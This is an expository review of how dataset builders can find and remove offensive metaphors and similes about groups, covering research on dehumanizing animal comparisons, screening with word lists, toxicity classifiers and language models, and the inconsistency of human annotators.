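Some comparisons of people to animals are compliments, such as having eagle eyes or the strength of an ox. *Intergroup metaphors* (Haslam, Holland and Stratemeyer, 2016) describes two 2011 experiments on what makes such comparisons offensive. In the first, participants rated forty common animal metaphors. The offensive ones tended to involve an animal that people dislike, or to imply that the target is less than human. These two features were only weakly related, which suggests two kinds of insult. Calling someone a rat, pig or leech transfers disgust to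 the person, while calling someone an ape or dog, which are not particularly disgusting animals, degrades the person by placing them below other humans.

The second experiment varied the circumstances in which one person calls another an animal. Participants found the metaphor more offensive when the tone was hostile rather than joking, when the target was a woman, and when the target belonged to another group. Isolated sentences in a dataset usually don't show the tone or the speaker's group, although they may show the target's sex.

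Comparisons to animals can also affect how people treat a group. In *Animalistic slurs increase harm by changing perceptions of social desirability* (Enock and Over, 2023), 208 British participants read quotations about two fictional political parties. The quotations about one party compared its members to animals such as rats, snakes and dogs, while those about the other were similar but mentioned no animals. Participants then rated their support for measures against each party, such as restricting its funding or signing a petition to dissolve it. Support averaged 58.2 out of 100 for the party compared to animals and 47.3 for the other.

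Participants attributed more bad traits and fewer good ones to the party that was compared to animals, and these differences predicted the extra support for harm. They attributed uniquely human traits, such as being cultured or arrogant, about equally to both parties, which doesn't fit the usual explanation that such language makes people see the targets as less human. A second experiment with another 208 people measured emotions instead of traits and led to the same conclusion.

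This seems to conflict with the 2011 finding that implied dehumanization makes a metaphor offensive, but the earlier participants rated what a speaker seemed to imply, while the later ones reported what they themselves believed after reading. A metaphor can be offensive because it denies someone's humanity, even if it persuades nobody. For the reading procedure, both results favour checking what the vehicle implies about the topic, not just whether the vehicle is an animal. Wiegand and colleagues' data also support this, since only 54% of their comparisons of people to non-human things were abusive, which is close to chance.

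Some pairings of topic and vehicle are reason enough to remove a sentence, even if the writer was joking. Comparisons of Black people to apes were long used to justify slavery and colonial rule, and Nazi propaganda portrayed Jews as rats. A sentence can also insult a group without naming it. *AnimalFarm* (2026), a study of hateful images with animal characters, points out that clothing, props and settings can convey a stereotype even when the character isn't human. Similarly, a sentence about a thieving magpie insults a group if the magpie wears that group's traditional dress.

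Metaphors can dehumanize people by comparing them to things as well as to animals. *When People are Floods* (Mendelsohn and Budak, 2025) studies seven kinds of metaphor for immigrants in American tweets, including water, war, commodities, physical pressure and vermin. It reports mixed evidence about their effects. In some experiments, animal metaphors increased support for restricting immigration, but in others extreme metaphors put conservative audiences off.

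Metaphors with the same kind of vehicle can convey different things. Otmakhova, Guida and Frermann (2026) note in *Not all ANIMALs are equal* that a "flood" of immigrants is something to stop, while a "tide" that raises all boats is welcome, although both vehicles are water. This is another reason to write down the property a sentence conveys before deciding whether it is an insult.

### Sentences that make a group look odd

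Checking whether a sentence attributes a bad property to its target works fairly well for individuals but misses a type of insult to groups. Wiegand and Ruppenhofer (2024), in *Oddballs and Misfits*, studied sentences such as the claim that gay people sprinkle flour over their gardens for good luck. Sprinkling flour isn't wicked or stupid, and the remark would be harmless if it were about one neighbour, but as a claim about gay people it presents them as strange.

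The researchers had crowdworkers write sentences about an unspecified "they" who did something unusual, so that nobody was asked to attack a real group. One researcher wrote a normal counterpart for each sentence. For "They eat cereal with water", the counterpart might be about eating cereal with milk. After other workers confirmed which sentences described unusual behaviour, the researchers replaced "they" with one of seven groups, including Muslims, women and Hispanics. Five members of that group then judged whether each sentence was abusive.

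On average, 85.7% of the sentences followed the expected pattern, in which unusual behaviour counted as abusive and normal behaviour did not. Of 1,028 real sentences from Twitter, 75.9% did. One reason for the lower figure is that ordinary behaviour can also be a stereotype, as in "Women usually prepare the food." The norms were explicitly Western, so the results may not apply elsewhere.

Wiegand and Ruppenhofer suggest that people take offence mainly because a claim about them isn't true. This would explain why even a flattering but unusual claim, such as that they can solve a Rubik's cube in under ten seconds, can be offensive. Readers can also check whether a claim is true. "Muslims pray at dawn" describes a real practice and isn't abusive, even though most people in Western countries don't do this.

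The same check works when a sentence compares someone to a member of a group. "She looked as out of place as a nun at a disco" relies on the fact that nuns seldom go to discos, and is hard to object to. "She looked as out of place as a nun in a library" implies that nuns don't read, which is false and rather insulting, so the sentence should be removed if religion is on the list.

### Irony, missing context and cultural knowledge

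Irony reverses the stated property, as in Fig-QA's example of a girl who was "as bubbly as still water", so a reader who relies on the adjective will misjudge the sentence. GPT-3 made the opposite mistake when it was given "He's got the swimming ability of a pack of dolphins" and produced "he's got none", which turns a compliment into an insult. Starting from what people associate with the vehicle, such as still water or dolphins, avoids both mistakes. It also helps with insults to groups, because "as lively as a retirement home" sounds positive and only works as irony if the audience thinks badly of the residents.

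Missing context is harder to deal with. "Your hands are like a shaky washing machine" could be mockery, but most of Wiegand and colleagues' raters took it as non-abusive, and it makes sense as concern for someone who is trembling. Each Fig-QA sentence comes with a paired sentence and an interpretation, but no description of the situation. It seems best to judge the sentences as later users will see them. A sentence that would be cruel only in an unusual situation can stay, while one that would seem kind only with a special explanation should count as an insult.

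The vehicle of a metaphor can mean different things in different cultures. According to *Why it's so offensive when we call people animals* (2017), owls represent wisdom in the West but foolishness in India, and "shark" in Persian refers to a man with little or no beard. Local history can also make a comparison much more offensive. *Dismissals for Social Media Hate Speech in South Africa* finds disparaging animal metaphors or images in 28 of 120 decisions about dismissed employees, and interprets them in light of apartheid. Someone unfamiliar with that history might see some of them as merely rude.

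Liu and colleagues estimated that 16.56% of Fig-QA's test items, or about 190, require cultural knowledge, mostly of the United States. Their volunteers chose the right interpretation for 90% of these items and about 95% of those that required knowledge of everyday objects. The volunteers judged only meaning, but someone who misunderstands a sentence is unlikely to judge its offensiveness correctly. Looking up an unfamiliar reference takes a minute and would prevent some of these errors.

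### How well language models recognise these insults

Language models have become much better at judging whether a figurative sentence is an insult, but published tests still show some weaknesses. On the sentences about odd behaviour, GPT-4 had an average F1 score of 76.2 without training for the task. A smaller model that Wiegand and Ruppenhofer trained with GPT-4's help scored 79.6, and a single human rater scored 82.5. Perspective API, a widely available tool for detecting abuse, scored 62.9.

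GPT-4 did much worse on true statements about unusual practices. Wiegand and Ruppenhofer collected 85 of these from Twitter, and GPT-4 correctly accepted 57.7% of them, compared with 89.4% for a human rater. A dataset builder who deleted every sentence GPT-4 flagged would therefore have removed many harmless sentences about religious minorities.

*Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which GPT-4o frequently misinterpreted hate disguised as metaphor. When Otmakhova and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.0 and Gemini 2.5 to find metaphors in ordinary text, both models found too many. They had F1 scores of about 33 and 34, while a small specialised model reached 78.

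Some of the apparent errors may reflect disagreement among people. Mendelsohn and Budak had about eight crowdworkers judge whether each of 1,600 tweets was metaphorical, and the workers' chance-corrected agreement was only 0.32. Mendelsohn and Budak's best system was considerably more accurate at identifying tweets that at least 80% of the workers found metaphorical than tweets that at least 30% did.

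All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably do better. However, *Sledgehammer or Scalpel* (August 2026) still reports clear limitations in both specially trained models and general language models. It attributes part of the problem to treating all implicit hate speech alike, even though some of it is fairly shallow and some depends on context.

### Deleting one sentence of a pair

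In paired data, a decision about one sentence also affects its partner. In Fig-QA's test, the model sees one sentence of a pair and has to choose between the literal interpretations of the two sentences, so the wrong answer for each sentence is the right answer for its partner.

When the demeaned group is the topic of a pair of similes, the whole pair usually has to be removed or rewritten. In "Old people drive like (parked cars/rally drivers)", deleting the first sentence leaves the second with the wrong answer "Old people drive very slowly", which states the insult literally. Deleting that answer too would leave the model with only one option. If the group appears only in one sentence's comparison, the other sentence can stay. For example, deleting the first sentence of "The lecture was as lively as a (retirement home/street carnival)" leaves the second with the wrong answer "The lecture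 was dull", which is harmless.

A sentence is less useful without its partner, though. Liu and colleagues also gave models an interpretation and had them choose the matching metaphor, which requires both sentences. They also counted how often a model got both sentences of a pair right. Without further training, GPT-3 Curie, a mid-sized version of GPT-3, was right on about 65% of single sentences but only 17% of pairs. Models tended to choose whichever interpretation was more probable in itself, regardless of the metaphor. Detecting this requires both sentences, because a model that does it gets one right and the other wrong.

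Deleting only one sentence of a pair can also distort the ordinary score, the share of sentences a model gets right. Imagine a test with 100 pairs, each containing one sentence with a kind meaning and one with an unkind meaning, and a model that always chooses the kind meaning. It gets 100 of 200 sentences right, or 50%. If a builder deletes the unkind sentence from 20 of the pairs, the same model gets 100 of 180 right, or about 56%.

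Deleting whole pairs avoids this but removes a harmless sentence along with many of the offensive ones. Liu and colleagues probably worked this way, since they describe validating "each pair by hand" and every portion of the released data has an even number of sentences. If so, the number of deleted sentences could be up to twice the number of offensive ones.

Wiegand and Ruppenhofer filtered their contrasting sentences individually and kept 901 unusual and 804 normal ones, so at least 97 unusual sentences no longer had a normal counterpart. This matters less for their dataset because their classifiers judge each sentence separately.

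## Finding the items that need a decision

A reader can apply a removal rule only to the items they see. In a small dataset, people can read every item, as three authors did for Fig-QA by dividing its 13,324 sentences among themselves. In a large dataset, someone has to choose which items to read, and any insult outside that selection stays in the dataset.

The table compares four ways of finding candidates. The reading time assumes ten seconds per item, which is a guess, but probably a reasonable one for single sentences.

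| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading everything | Every item, and the rule | A decision on each item | About 28 hours for the 10,256 sentences in Fig-QA | Insults the reader overlooks or doesn't understand |
| Word list | The items, and a list of words | The items that contain a listed word | Almost nothing to run, but some work to compile | Insults in unlisted words, and insults that have to be inferred |
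| Toxicity classifier | The items, and a cut-off score | A score for each item | Little | Insults unlike the ones in its training data |
| Language model | The rule, and each item | A label, with a reason if the prompt asks for one | A few dollars for a dataset the size of Fig-QA | Insults the model misreads, which vary with the set-up |

Someone who reads the whole dataset can decide on each item directly. A word list, a classifier or a language model works best as a screen that selects a smaller set of items for somebody to read. Two measures of how well a screen works are its sensitivity, which is the share of rule-breaking items it flags, and its false positive rate, which is the share of acceptable items it flags by mistake.

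Suppose 100 of 10,000 sentences break the rule, and a screen has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%. It flags 80 of the bad sentences and 495 of the 9,900 good ones. At ten seconds per sentence, someone can read those 575 in about an hour and a half, instead of 28 hours for the full set, but 20 bad sentences remain among the ones nobody reads. Because a missed sentence stays in the dataset and a false alarm takes only ten seconds to check, a builder who plans to read the flagged items should set the screen to flag too many sentences rather than too few.

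Deleting the flagged items without reading them would, in this example, remove 495 harmless sentences along with 80 bad ones, and the harmless ones may disproportionately mention particular groups.

### Word lists

How a program matches words affects which items it flags. A program that searches for strings of letters will flag "classic" because it contains "ass". One that matches only exact words will miss "morons" if the list has only "moron".

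The bigger problem with word lists is that many insults contain no word that belongs on one. Most of the abusive posts that Yin and Zubiaga examined had no such word, and newly invented insults like those in Fig-QA are probably even less likely to contain one.

Even deciding which single words are offensive is harder than it sounds. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights organisation, had to do this when it compiled a list of 7,776 words for making passphrases, where people roll five dice to choose each word. An older list had many vulgar, rare and confusing words. EFF started with words that a Ghent University research group had found to be familiar to English speakers. Staff tried to remove by hand as many profane, insulting, sensitive or emotionally charged words as they could, and also filtered the words against several public lists of vulgar English.

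KeePassXC, a password manager that includes a copy of the list, later found more to remove. Its developers first deleted "grope", "hardcore" and "swinger" for possible offence. KeePassXC's *Update eff_large.wordlist* filled the three gaps with "grouch", "hardball" and "swindle", and replaced five more words for related reasons:

- "Footsie" went because it is flirtatious.
- "Gonad" went as potentially sensitive anatomy.
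- "Islamist" went as politically sensitive.
- "Marxism" followed it because the contributor, who describes themselves as left-wing, wanted to be consistent.
- An old word for Thai went because "twins" was also on the list, and the two together could form a slur for conjoined twins.

The same update replaced many brand names and variant spellings, such as "ebay" and "yoyo", so it removed far fewer offensive words than its length suggests. KeePassXC's changelog for version 2.7.2, published in October 2022, describes the whole change as replacing offensive words.

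Eight words out of 7,776 is about 0.1%, which is a good result for EFF if all eight were oversights. But some probably weren't. "Marxism" is hardly profane or insulting, and EFF's staff may have kept it deliberately. EFF's article describes the kinds of words it removed in a single phrase, without a definition or examples, so readers can't tell whether EFF missed a word or applied a different standard. Replacements can also cause offense. "Gonad" became "golly", a mild exclamation that in Britain is also the name of a doll caricaturing Black people.

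A stricter reader can remove far more words. In *removal of words that could result in "offensive" combinations?*, a discussion about another passphrase tool, passwdqc, the maintainer describes applying strict criteria by hand to a list of common English words. After a few hours, the maintainer had finished only the letter "a" and kept just 55% of its words. They expected the resulting passphrases to be "kind of toothless" and much harder to remember.

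Another contributor to the passwdqc discussion looked for a better public list but couldn't easily find one that was up to date and sorted into categories. Most lists on GitHub had the same 300 to 500 words, while one of the lists EFF used had about 1,300. Merging several public lists may therefore add fewer words than their combined length suggests.

The discussion also raises the problem KeePassXC had with "twins", where harmless words can be offensive in combination. Passphrases produce such combinations by accident, but similes combine words deliberately. For example, "old", "people", "parked" and "cars" would be safe on any passphrase list, but "Old people drive like parked cars" insults a group.

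### Lists and reading in GoEmotions

A list can also pick out sentences for someone to read, without implying that anything is wrong with them. Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020), in *GoEmotions*, used lists in this way and in several others. Their dataset has 58,009 comments from the discussion site Reddit, labelled for the emotions that they express. They describe the following steps:

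1. They took Reddit comments from 2005 to January 2019, kept subreddits (forums on a single topic) with at least 10,000 comments, and dropped deleted and non-English comments.
2. They compiled four lists: offensive or adult terms, vulgar terms (meaning milder profanity), identity terms and religion terms.
3. They removed subreddits that were unsafe for work and where 10% or more of the comments had offensive, adult or vulgar words.
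4. They removed every remaining comment that contained an offensive or adult term. They kept comments that were merely vulgar, because they considered these central to learning about negative emotions.
5. They read the comments with identity terms and, "to the best of our judgment", removed those that insulted an ethnic group, a gender, disabled people or people of a particular sexual orientation.
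6. They balanced the rest by length, sentiment, emotion and subreddit, which left 315,000 comments from 482 subreddits, and drew a random sample for labelling.
7. They masked people's names and religion terms, replacing each with a placeholder.

Much of this is sensible. Each list leads to a different action, so a swear word isn't treated the same way as the name of an ethnic group. Reading comments that contain identity terms is much better than deleting them, since most mentions of a group are presumably harmless.

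This method can miss insults that contain no term from the offensive or identity lists, because those comments can go to sampling without anyone judging them. For example, someone in a thread about an ethnic group might reply, "They'd steal the wheels off a moving bus." The reply demeans the group, but "they" isn't an identity term, so nobody reads the reply at step 5. "The lecture was as lively as a retirement home" would also get through unless the identity list included places where old people live.

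Demszky and colleagues believe their lists are comprehensive but acknowledge that they may be incomplete. Longer lists would only partly help. Adding "retirement home" would catch one simile but miss the next, about a bingo hall, and a list that included "they" would flag too many items to be useful.

Insults to religious groups are a separate gap, because step 5 doesn't include religion among the grounds for removal and masking conceals only the target. If a comment called the followers of some religion dishonest, masking would remove the religion's name but leave the accusation. Readers of the released file could still see that the comment insults a religious group, though not which one. Similarly, masking a person's name turns an insult to an identifiable person into something close to a generic insult.

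At least three people did later read each comment in the final dataset, but their task was to identify the writer's emotions. They had a checkbox for comments that were difficult to label. A second checkbox for comments that demean a group would have added very little work and covered every comment, including those without listed words. The raters saw the comments before masking, so they could have caught insults to religions.

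The order of the steps also affects how long the reading takes. If Demszky and colleagues worked in the order they describe, they reviewed comments from a pool of well over 315,000, most of which never reached the dataset. At ten seconds a comment, reading 315,000 would take 875 hours, while reading only the final 58,009 would take about 161. A builder who samples first can read a much larger share of what they release in the same time.

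Vasantharajan, Benhur and colleagues (2022), in *TamilEmo*, adopted a similar manual step for 42,686 Tamil YouTube comments, mostly about film trailers. They read comments to find and remove those harmful to a religion, ethnicity, gender, sexual orientation or disability, again using their own judgement. They added religion to the grounds for removal, and they don't mention a word list in describing this step. If they read every comment, they might have noticed insults that the GoEmotions lists would have missed.

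However, their description may not be an exact record. They closely follow the wording of GoEmotions and state that they removed non-English comments, which would have left no dataset in Tamil. Neither team reports how many comments it read or removed during manual review.

### Toxicity classifiers

A toxicity classifier can flag a sentence that contains no listed word. Developers train it on comments that people have labelled as toxic or acceptable, and it learns which combinations of words tend to go with each label. It then gives each new sentence a score, often between 0 and 1. The dataset builder chooses a cut-off and reads everything above it. A lower cut-off catches more insults but also produces more false alarms.

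The score reflects the labels in the training data, which may not match the builder's rule. "He has a face like a dropped pie" may well score higher than "Old people drive like parked cars", because it is more obviously rude to someone. Under the rule set out earlier, with age on the list of protected traits, only the second has to be removed. A classifier also won't reflect changes to the list unless somebody retrains it.

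Before choosing a cut-off, a builder should run the classifier on a few hundred items that someone has already judged under the rule. If many of the rule-breaking items score low, no reasonable cut-off will catch them. This can happen with subtle insults. Perspective API did much worse than a single human rater on the sentences that made a group look odd.

Perspective API, for years the usual choice for this work, is also shutting down. According to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will run until December 31, 2026, and its operator won't offer direct support for moving to another tool. New datasets shouldn't depend on it. Anyone with a half-finished dataset should score the remaining items before that date and save all the scores, because they will be impossible to reproduce afterwards.

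If a classifier runs on someone else's servers, the operator can shut it down or retrain it. After retraining, the same sentence may get a different score. A classifier that the builder can download and store will keep giving the same scores even if its developers abandon it, so a stored copy is safer for a screen that other people may need to check. It will gradually fall behind new slang, so the builder should look up when the developers last updated it.

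### Language models that apply the written rule

A language model can work from the rule itself. The prompt contains the rule, the list of protected traits, some worked examples and the sentence to judge. The model returns a label and, if asked, the clause of the rule the sentence breaks and the property the sentence attributes to its topic. To add a protected trait, the builder only has to edit the prompt and run the model again.

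The main difficulty is that a model can be very consistent without being right. A program that flagged every sentence would give identical answers each time and be useless. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, measured consistency separately from agreement with people. They had seven language models label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and for hate speech. They also varied three features of the task that a researcher might reasonably choose either way:

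- The model judged offensive language and hate speech in separate requests, or together with offensive language first, or together with hate speech first.
- It saw one tweet at a time or six.
- It gave only labels, or labels with a confidence score from 0% to 100%.

This makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 task designs. The definitions stayed the same in all of them, and each model labelled every tweet three times under each design.

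When a model labelled the same tweets again under the same design, its median chance-corrected agreement (kappa) with itself was 0.91. When the design changed, the median fell to 0.76. Agreement with the majority of human raters was only 0.54. GPT-5.4 agreed best with people, with an average of 0.59.

The 0.91 agreement across three runs of one prompt doesn't show that the screen was accurate. The models also weren't necessarily wrong on every tweet where they differed from people, despite the agreement of only 0.54, since people disagree about offensiveness and a majority can be mistaken. Reiter and colleagues don't treat the human labels as the truth. But a builder who wants a model to find what human readers would find should pay most attention to the 0.54.

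The models flagged between 14.5% and 53.0% of the same tweets as hate speech, depending on the model and the design. Random sampling error for 3,000 tweets would be about 1.7 percentage points either way, but the margin grew to 17.7 points when Reiter and colleagues included the choice of model and design. Reporting that a language model found hate speech in 4% of items therefore means little without the model's name and the full prompt.

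Seemingly trivial changes to a prompt can affect the labels, and the effects differ between models. Showing six tweets at once lowered the share labelled offensive by 5.9 points on average. The share fell by 20 points for Llama 3.1 8B, the least consistent model, and barely changed for GPT-5.4. The same change raised the share labelled as hate speech for three models and lowered it for four. Asking for a confidence score raised the share labelled offensive by 2.3 points.

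Human raters are also sensitive to task design, though less than models are. Reiter and colleagues reanalysed 44,900 human ratings of the same tweets, collected with five versions of the task. The share of tweets labelled offensive had a standard deviation of 3.3 points across these versions, compared with 4.6 for the models in the six designs without confidence scores. The comparison is rough because people and models didn't get the same versions. Asking about offensive language and hate speech together made people label fewer tweets offensive and models label more, so testing a prompt on colleagues won't show how a model will respond to it.

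Reiter and colleagues warn against using confidence scores instead of comparing designs. Confidence matched a model's agreement with itself much better than its agreement with people, and it fell when the model labeled tweets in groups of six. The warning is fair, but the scores may still help a reader decide which tweets to review first. GPT-5.4 changed its offensive-language label between designs for 14.3% of tweets. A randomly chosen tweet whose label changed had lower confidence than one whose label didn't about 93% of the time for GPT-5.4, but only 71% of the time for GPT-4o-mini.

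The study differs in important ways from a screen for similes. The models labelled nearly four in five of the tweets offensive, whereas most sentences in a dataset like Fig-QA are harmless. The tweets were full of explicit abuse, and the prompts defined offensive language and hate speech in general terms instead of giving a removal rule with a list of traits. Reiter and colleagues didn't vary the wording of the prompt or test models from Anthropic or Google. Newer models may be more consistent, and a builder can check this with little effort.

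Cost is hardly an obstacle. Labelling the 3,000 tweets three times, one tweet at a time and without confidence scores, cost $12.33 with GPT-5.4 and $0.73 with GPT-4o-mini. At those prices, one pass over Fig-QA's 10,256 sentences would cost about $14 with GPT-5.4 or $0.83 with GPT-4o-mini. Including the full rule would make the prompt longer and somewhat more expensive. Labelling sentences in groups of six reduces the cost by about three-quarters, but saving ten dollars doesn't justify the risk that a sentence's label may depend on the others in its group.

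### Combining the methods

People should read every sentence in a dataset the size of Fig-QA, which takes one person less than a week. A language model is most useful afterwards. The builder can use it to apply the rule to every sentence, then reread those that the model flagged and the reader kept. Running the model first and showing its labels to the reader would save no reading, and might make the reader less attentive to unflagged sentences.

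If a corpus is too large to read in full, someone should read each item that contains an identity term, scores above the cut-off, or is flagged by a language model under either of two prompt designs. Requiring all the screens to agree would leave fewer items to read, but would miss those that only one screen can catch. A word list will reliably find a rare slur that a model happens to overlook, and a model may recognise the insult in the retirement home simile, which contains no listed word.

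These screens may all miss an insult that depends on local history or on a stereotype that is rare in English text. A third prompt or a longer list won't necessarily catch it, but a reader who knows the culture might notice it at once.

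## What a single reader's judgement can and cannot establish

Word lists and models can narrow down which items to read, but a person usually makes the final decision about each item, often alone. Three of Fig-QA's four authors, for instance, seem to have divided the sentences among themselves. If a sentence stays in such a dataset, a later user learns only that one reader, on one occasion, found it acceptable or overlooked a problem. A different reader, or the same reader a month later, might have removed it.

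### Three sources of error

Survey researchers have long treated people's answers as imperfect measurements. Someone who watched three hours of television a day last week may report two hours in one interview and four in the next. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, apply this idea to labels:

> observed label = true label + difficulty of the item + tendency of the reader + noise of the session

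For reader i judging item j on occasion t, the formula is:

> Yᵢⱼₜ = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

The true label is μⱼ, and the other three terms are errors:

- βⱼ comes from the item and affects everyone who reads it. Any reader might hesitate over whether "The villain is as beautiful as the Joker" mocks a disfigurement.
- ρᵢ comes from the reader and stays the same from day to day. Some people keep most borderline items, and others remove most of them.
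- σᵢⱼₜ comes from the occasion. A tired reader may pass over a sentence in the evening that they would have caught in the morning.

A label is usually yes or no, so Chew and colleagues treat the sum as a hidden score and convert it into the probability that the reader gives the correct label. With the usual S-shaped (logistic) curve, a score of 3 means a 95% chance of being correct and a score of 0 means 50%. If a careless reader's tendency lowers every score by 1, their chance of being correct falls from 95% to 88% on an easy item and from 50% to 27% on a hard one. Testing a new reader on obvious insults therefore shows very little about how they will handle doubtful ones.

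The formula gives each item one true label. For subjective tasks, Chew and colleagues also allow each reader their own true label, μⱼ + δᵢⱼ, where δᵢⱼ is that reader's interpretation of that item. They illustrate the difference with two imaginary readers who each judge four remarks twice. One reader finds "You're being ridiculous" offensive both times and the other finds it acceptable both times, so they have different standards. Both change their minds about "Oh, that's just perfect", which is ambiguous without context. Both consider sarcasm offensive, but one misses it both times in "Whatever you say, boss", which is a stable tendency. One reader makes a one-time mistake on "That's the dumbest thing I've ever heard".

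When two readers apply different standards, the removal rule determines whether either has made an error. If the rule lists age as a protected trait, a reader who keeps jokes about old drivers because they seem harmless has made a mistake. If the only instruction is to remove offensive items, keeping the jokes is as defensible as removing them.

### Why one reading cannot separate them

A single reader's judgement does not show why the reader made it. Suppose a reader keeps "The lecture was as lively as a bingo hall" under a rule against insults based on age. The record would be the same whether the sentence is ambiguous (bingo halls can be noisy), the reader never notices jokes about old people, or the reader was distracted.

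What extra readings can establish depends on what differs between them. Asking the same person to reread a sentence a month later can show that their judgement is unstable, but they may also make the same mistake both times. If two people read different halves of a dataset and one removes twice as many items, that person may be stricter or may have received the half with more offensive items. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that their method can confuse the sources of error when there are few readers or few repeated readings.

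Thinking harder about the item doesn't settle the matter either. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, expected each person to label ambiguous items inconsistently, and to label matters of opinion consistently but differently from other people. Two researchers sorted items as ambiguous, subjective or straightforward, but their chance-corrected agreement on offensive language was only 0.26. Across all the tasks in the study, their categories had no significant relationship with how consistently people had labelled the items.

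To estimate the sources separately, Chew and colleagues used an existing dataset of 500 sentence pairs. Four annotators had judged whether one sentence in each pair followed from the other and had explained their labels. Two months later, the same annotators judged whether the explanations made sense, without knowing who had written them.

Whether errors varied more between items or between annotators depended on the definition of an error. When Chew and colleagues counted any departure from the group's preferred label, items varied more than annotators did, with standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on the hidden scale. When they counted only labels whose explanation the same annotator later rejected, the standard deviations were 0.05 for items and 1.19 for annotators. Annotators tended to depart from the group on the same items, but they differed a lot in how often they rejected their own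 explanations.

Chew and colleagues also report a standard deviation of 0.22 between trials as evidence of noise within a reader. This evidence is fairly weak, because the two "trials" were two ways of scoring the same label, not two sittings. The figures for differences between people are also rough, because there were only four annotators. The study is more useful for showing how to separate these sources of variation than for predicting how large each will be in a set of similes.

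### Items that divide readers

The text of a comment contains some information about how much people will disagree over it, so disagreement does not depend only on who happens to read it. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, trained models to predict disagreement from the text in three large datasets of offensive, hateful and toxic comments. The best correlations between predicted and actual disagreement were 0.39, 0.45 and 0.31, so these models left most of the variation unexplained.

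Zhang and Çöltekin also measure how far an item splits people into opposing camps, as opposed to spreading them along a scale:

> opposition = 2 × min(P_low, P_high) × (1 − P_mid)

Here P_low, P_mid and P_high are the shares of raters who chose the bottom, middle and top of the scale. One comment joked that Donald Trump would enjoy April Fools' Day because fake news is acceptable then. Three raters called it offensive and three did not, so its score is 2 × 0.5 × 1 = 1, the maximum. Another comment told men not to call their girlfriends derogatory names, which it quoted. Two of five raters called it offensive, so its score is 2 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.8. A single reader would have recorded each comment only as offensive or acceptable. The models often underestimated the opposition on the most divisive comments, so a dataset builder can't rely on a program to find them.

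In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) had six crowdworkers decide whether German comments on political parties' TikTok accounts were hostile to immigrants. Pairs of workers agreed on 91–95% of comments in the clearest topics, but on only 56–69% in contested ones such as border control and Islam. Some of the contested topics had as few as ten comments, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

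An expert then relabelled 120 of the comments without seeing the crowdworkers' answers. The expert matched the majority on 96% of the comments where the workers had been unanimous, but on only 72% of those where they had split. This gap is what one would expect if the workers split partly because those comments were harder to label.

### Strict and lenient readers

In Hakimi and colleagues' trial round, all six workers labelled the same 200 comments, which makes it a good test of how strict each worker was. One worker marked 34% as hostile to immigrants, while the others marked between 15.5% and 30%. In the main round, where the workers mostly saw different comments, the same worker marked 37% and the others 16–29%. All six passed every attention check in the main round, so inattention doesn't explain the gap.

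However, this worker wasn't equally strict about everything. They marked 65% of comments about welfare and economic competition as hostile, compared with 18–33% for the others. For comments rallying support for the AfD, a far-right party, they marked 6%, which was within the others' range of 2–8%. In the model's terms, much of what looks like a general tendency (ρ) was an interpretation of particular subjects (δ). Raising the threshold for all of this worker's labels therefore wouldn't properly correct for their strictness.

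Hakimi and colleagues used 3,800 comments as training data, and only one worker read each comment. Whether a comment about welfare counted as hostile probably depended a good deal on which worker read it.

Expert annotators who share a codebook can still apply different thresholds. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (Baes, Kang and colleagues, 2026), the annotators were psychology professors and doctoral students who specialised in stigma, and their codebook contained definitions, decision rules and examples. In the third round of labelling, a new doctoral student joined two returning annotators. The new student found stigma in 66.7% of the 150 texts, while the returning annotators found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. The returning annotators agreed with each other on 69% of the texts, but with the new student on only 54% and 55%.

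If each annotator had been the sole reader and removed every text they considered stigmatising, the newcomer would have removed 100 texts and the others 45 and 37. These numbers don't show who was right. The team settled its disagreements through discussion and revised the guidelines afterwards, which suggests that the codebook had left some room for interpretation. The newcomer may also have just needed more practice, and a sole reader would have had no colleagues whose judgements could reveal this.

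### The same reader on another day

Abercrombie and colleagues measured how often people contradict themselves. They had crowdworkers label 50 items for each of four tasks, including offensive language, then repeat the work two weeks later. The 16 people who finished both rounds gave the same answer 74.2% of the time overall and 74.4% of the time for offensive language. Even the most consistent person repeated 81.5% of their answers.

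In Abercrombie and colleagues' study of offensive language, two different people gave the same answer 68.3% of the time, only about six percentage points less often than one person did when judging the same item twice. Some apparent differences of opinion may therefore be individual inconsistency. But the study used items on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so most of a normal dataset should be easier to judge. The sample was also small, and some workers may not have been paying attention.

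Researchers rarely check whether annotators agree with themselves. Abercrombie and colleagues searched a repository of more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found 56 that reported it. Many of the other papers had no annotators, but 56 is still a tiny number. Two of the 56 examined the effect of waiting longer before asking again, and both found that consistency declined with time. Asking again after ten minutes mostly tests whether annotators remember their first answer.

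One worker's standard may also have changed during the TikTok labelling. That worker marked 30% of comments as hostile in the trial round and 16.5% in the main round. Milder comments in the main round could explain the fall, but three other workers' rates rose slightly. The worker seems more likely to have become more lenient, though differences in the comments each person received could also have contributed.

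Even the person who devised a set of labels can apply them inconsistently. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled each segment's function with one of seven words, such as "disruption" or "return". The expert, who had devised the scheme, did this three times for each myth, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. The divisions were fairly stable, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.47–0.73, but the labels were not, at 0.17–0.29.

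The study followed only one reader, and Sumerian myths are very different from insulting similes. But its scheme was just the seven words, without definitions, and the instruction "remove anything offensive" is similarly undefined. A reader given that instruction might pause at the same uncomfortable sentences each time and still decide differently about whether to remove them.

Some readers are much more consistent. For *ToxiFrench* (2025), a dataset of French comments, the main annotator relabelled 500 comments and gave the same answer 97–98% of the time. The sample was balanced rather than made up of comments known to divide people, which probably explains much of the difference from Abercrombie and colleagues' results. The annotator also marked nearly 10% of the comments "maybe". Allowing that answer may be better than forcing a decision the reader would later reverse.

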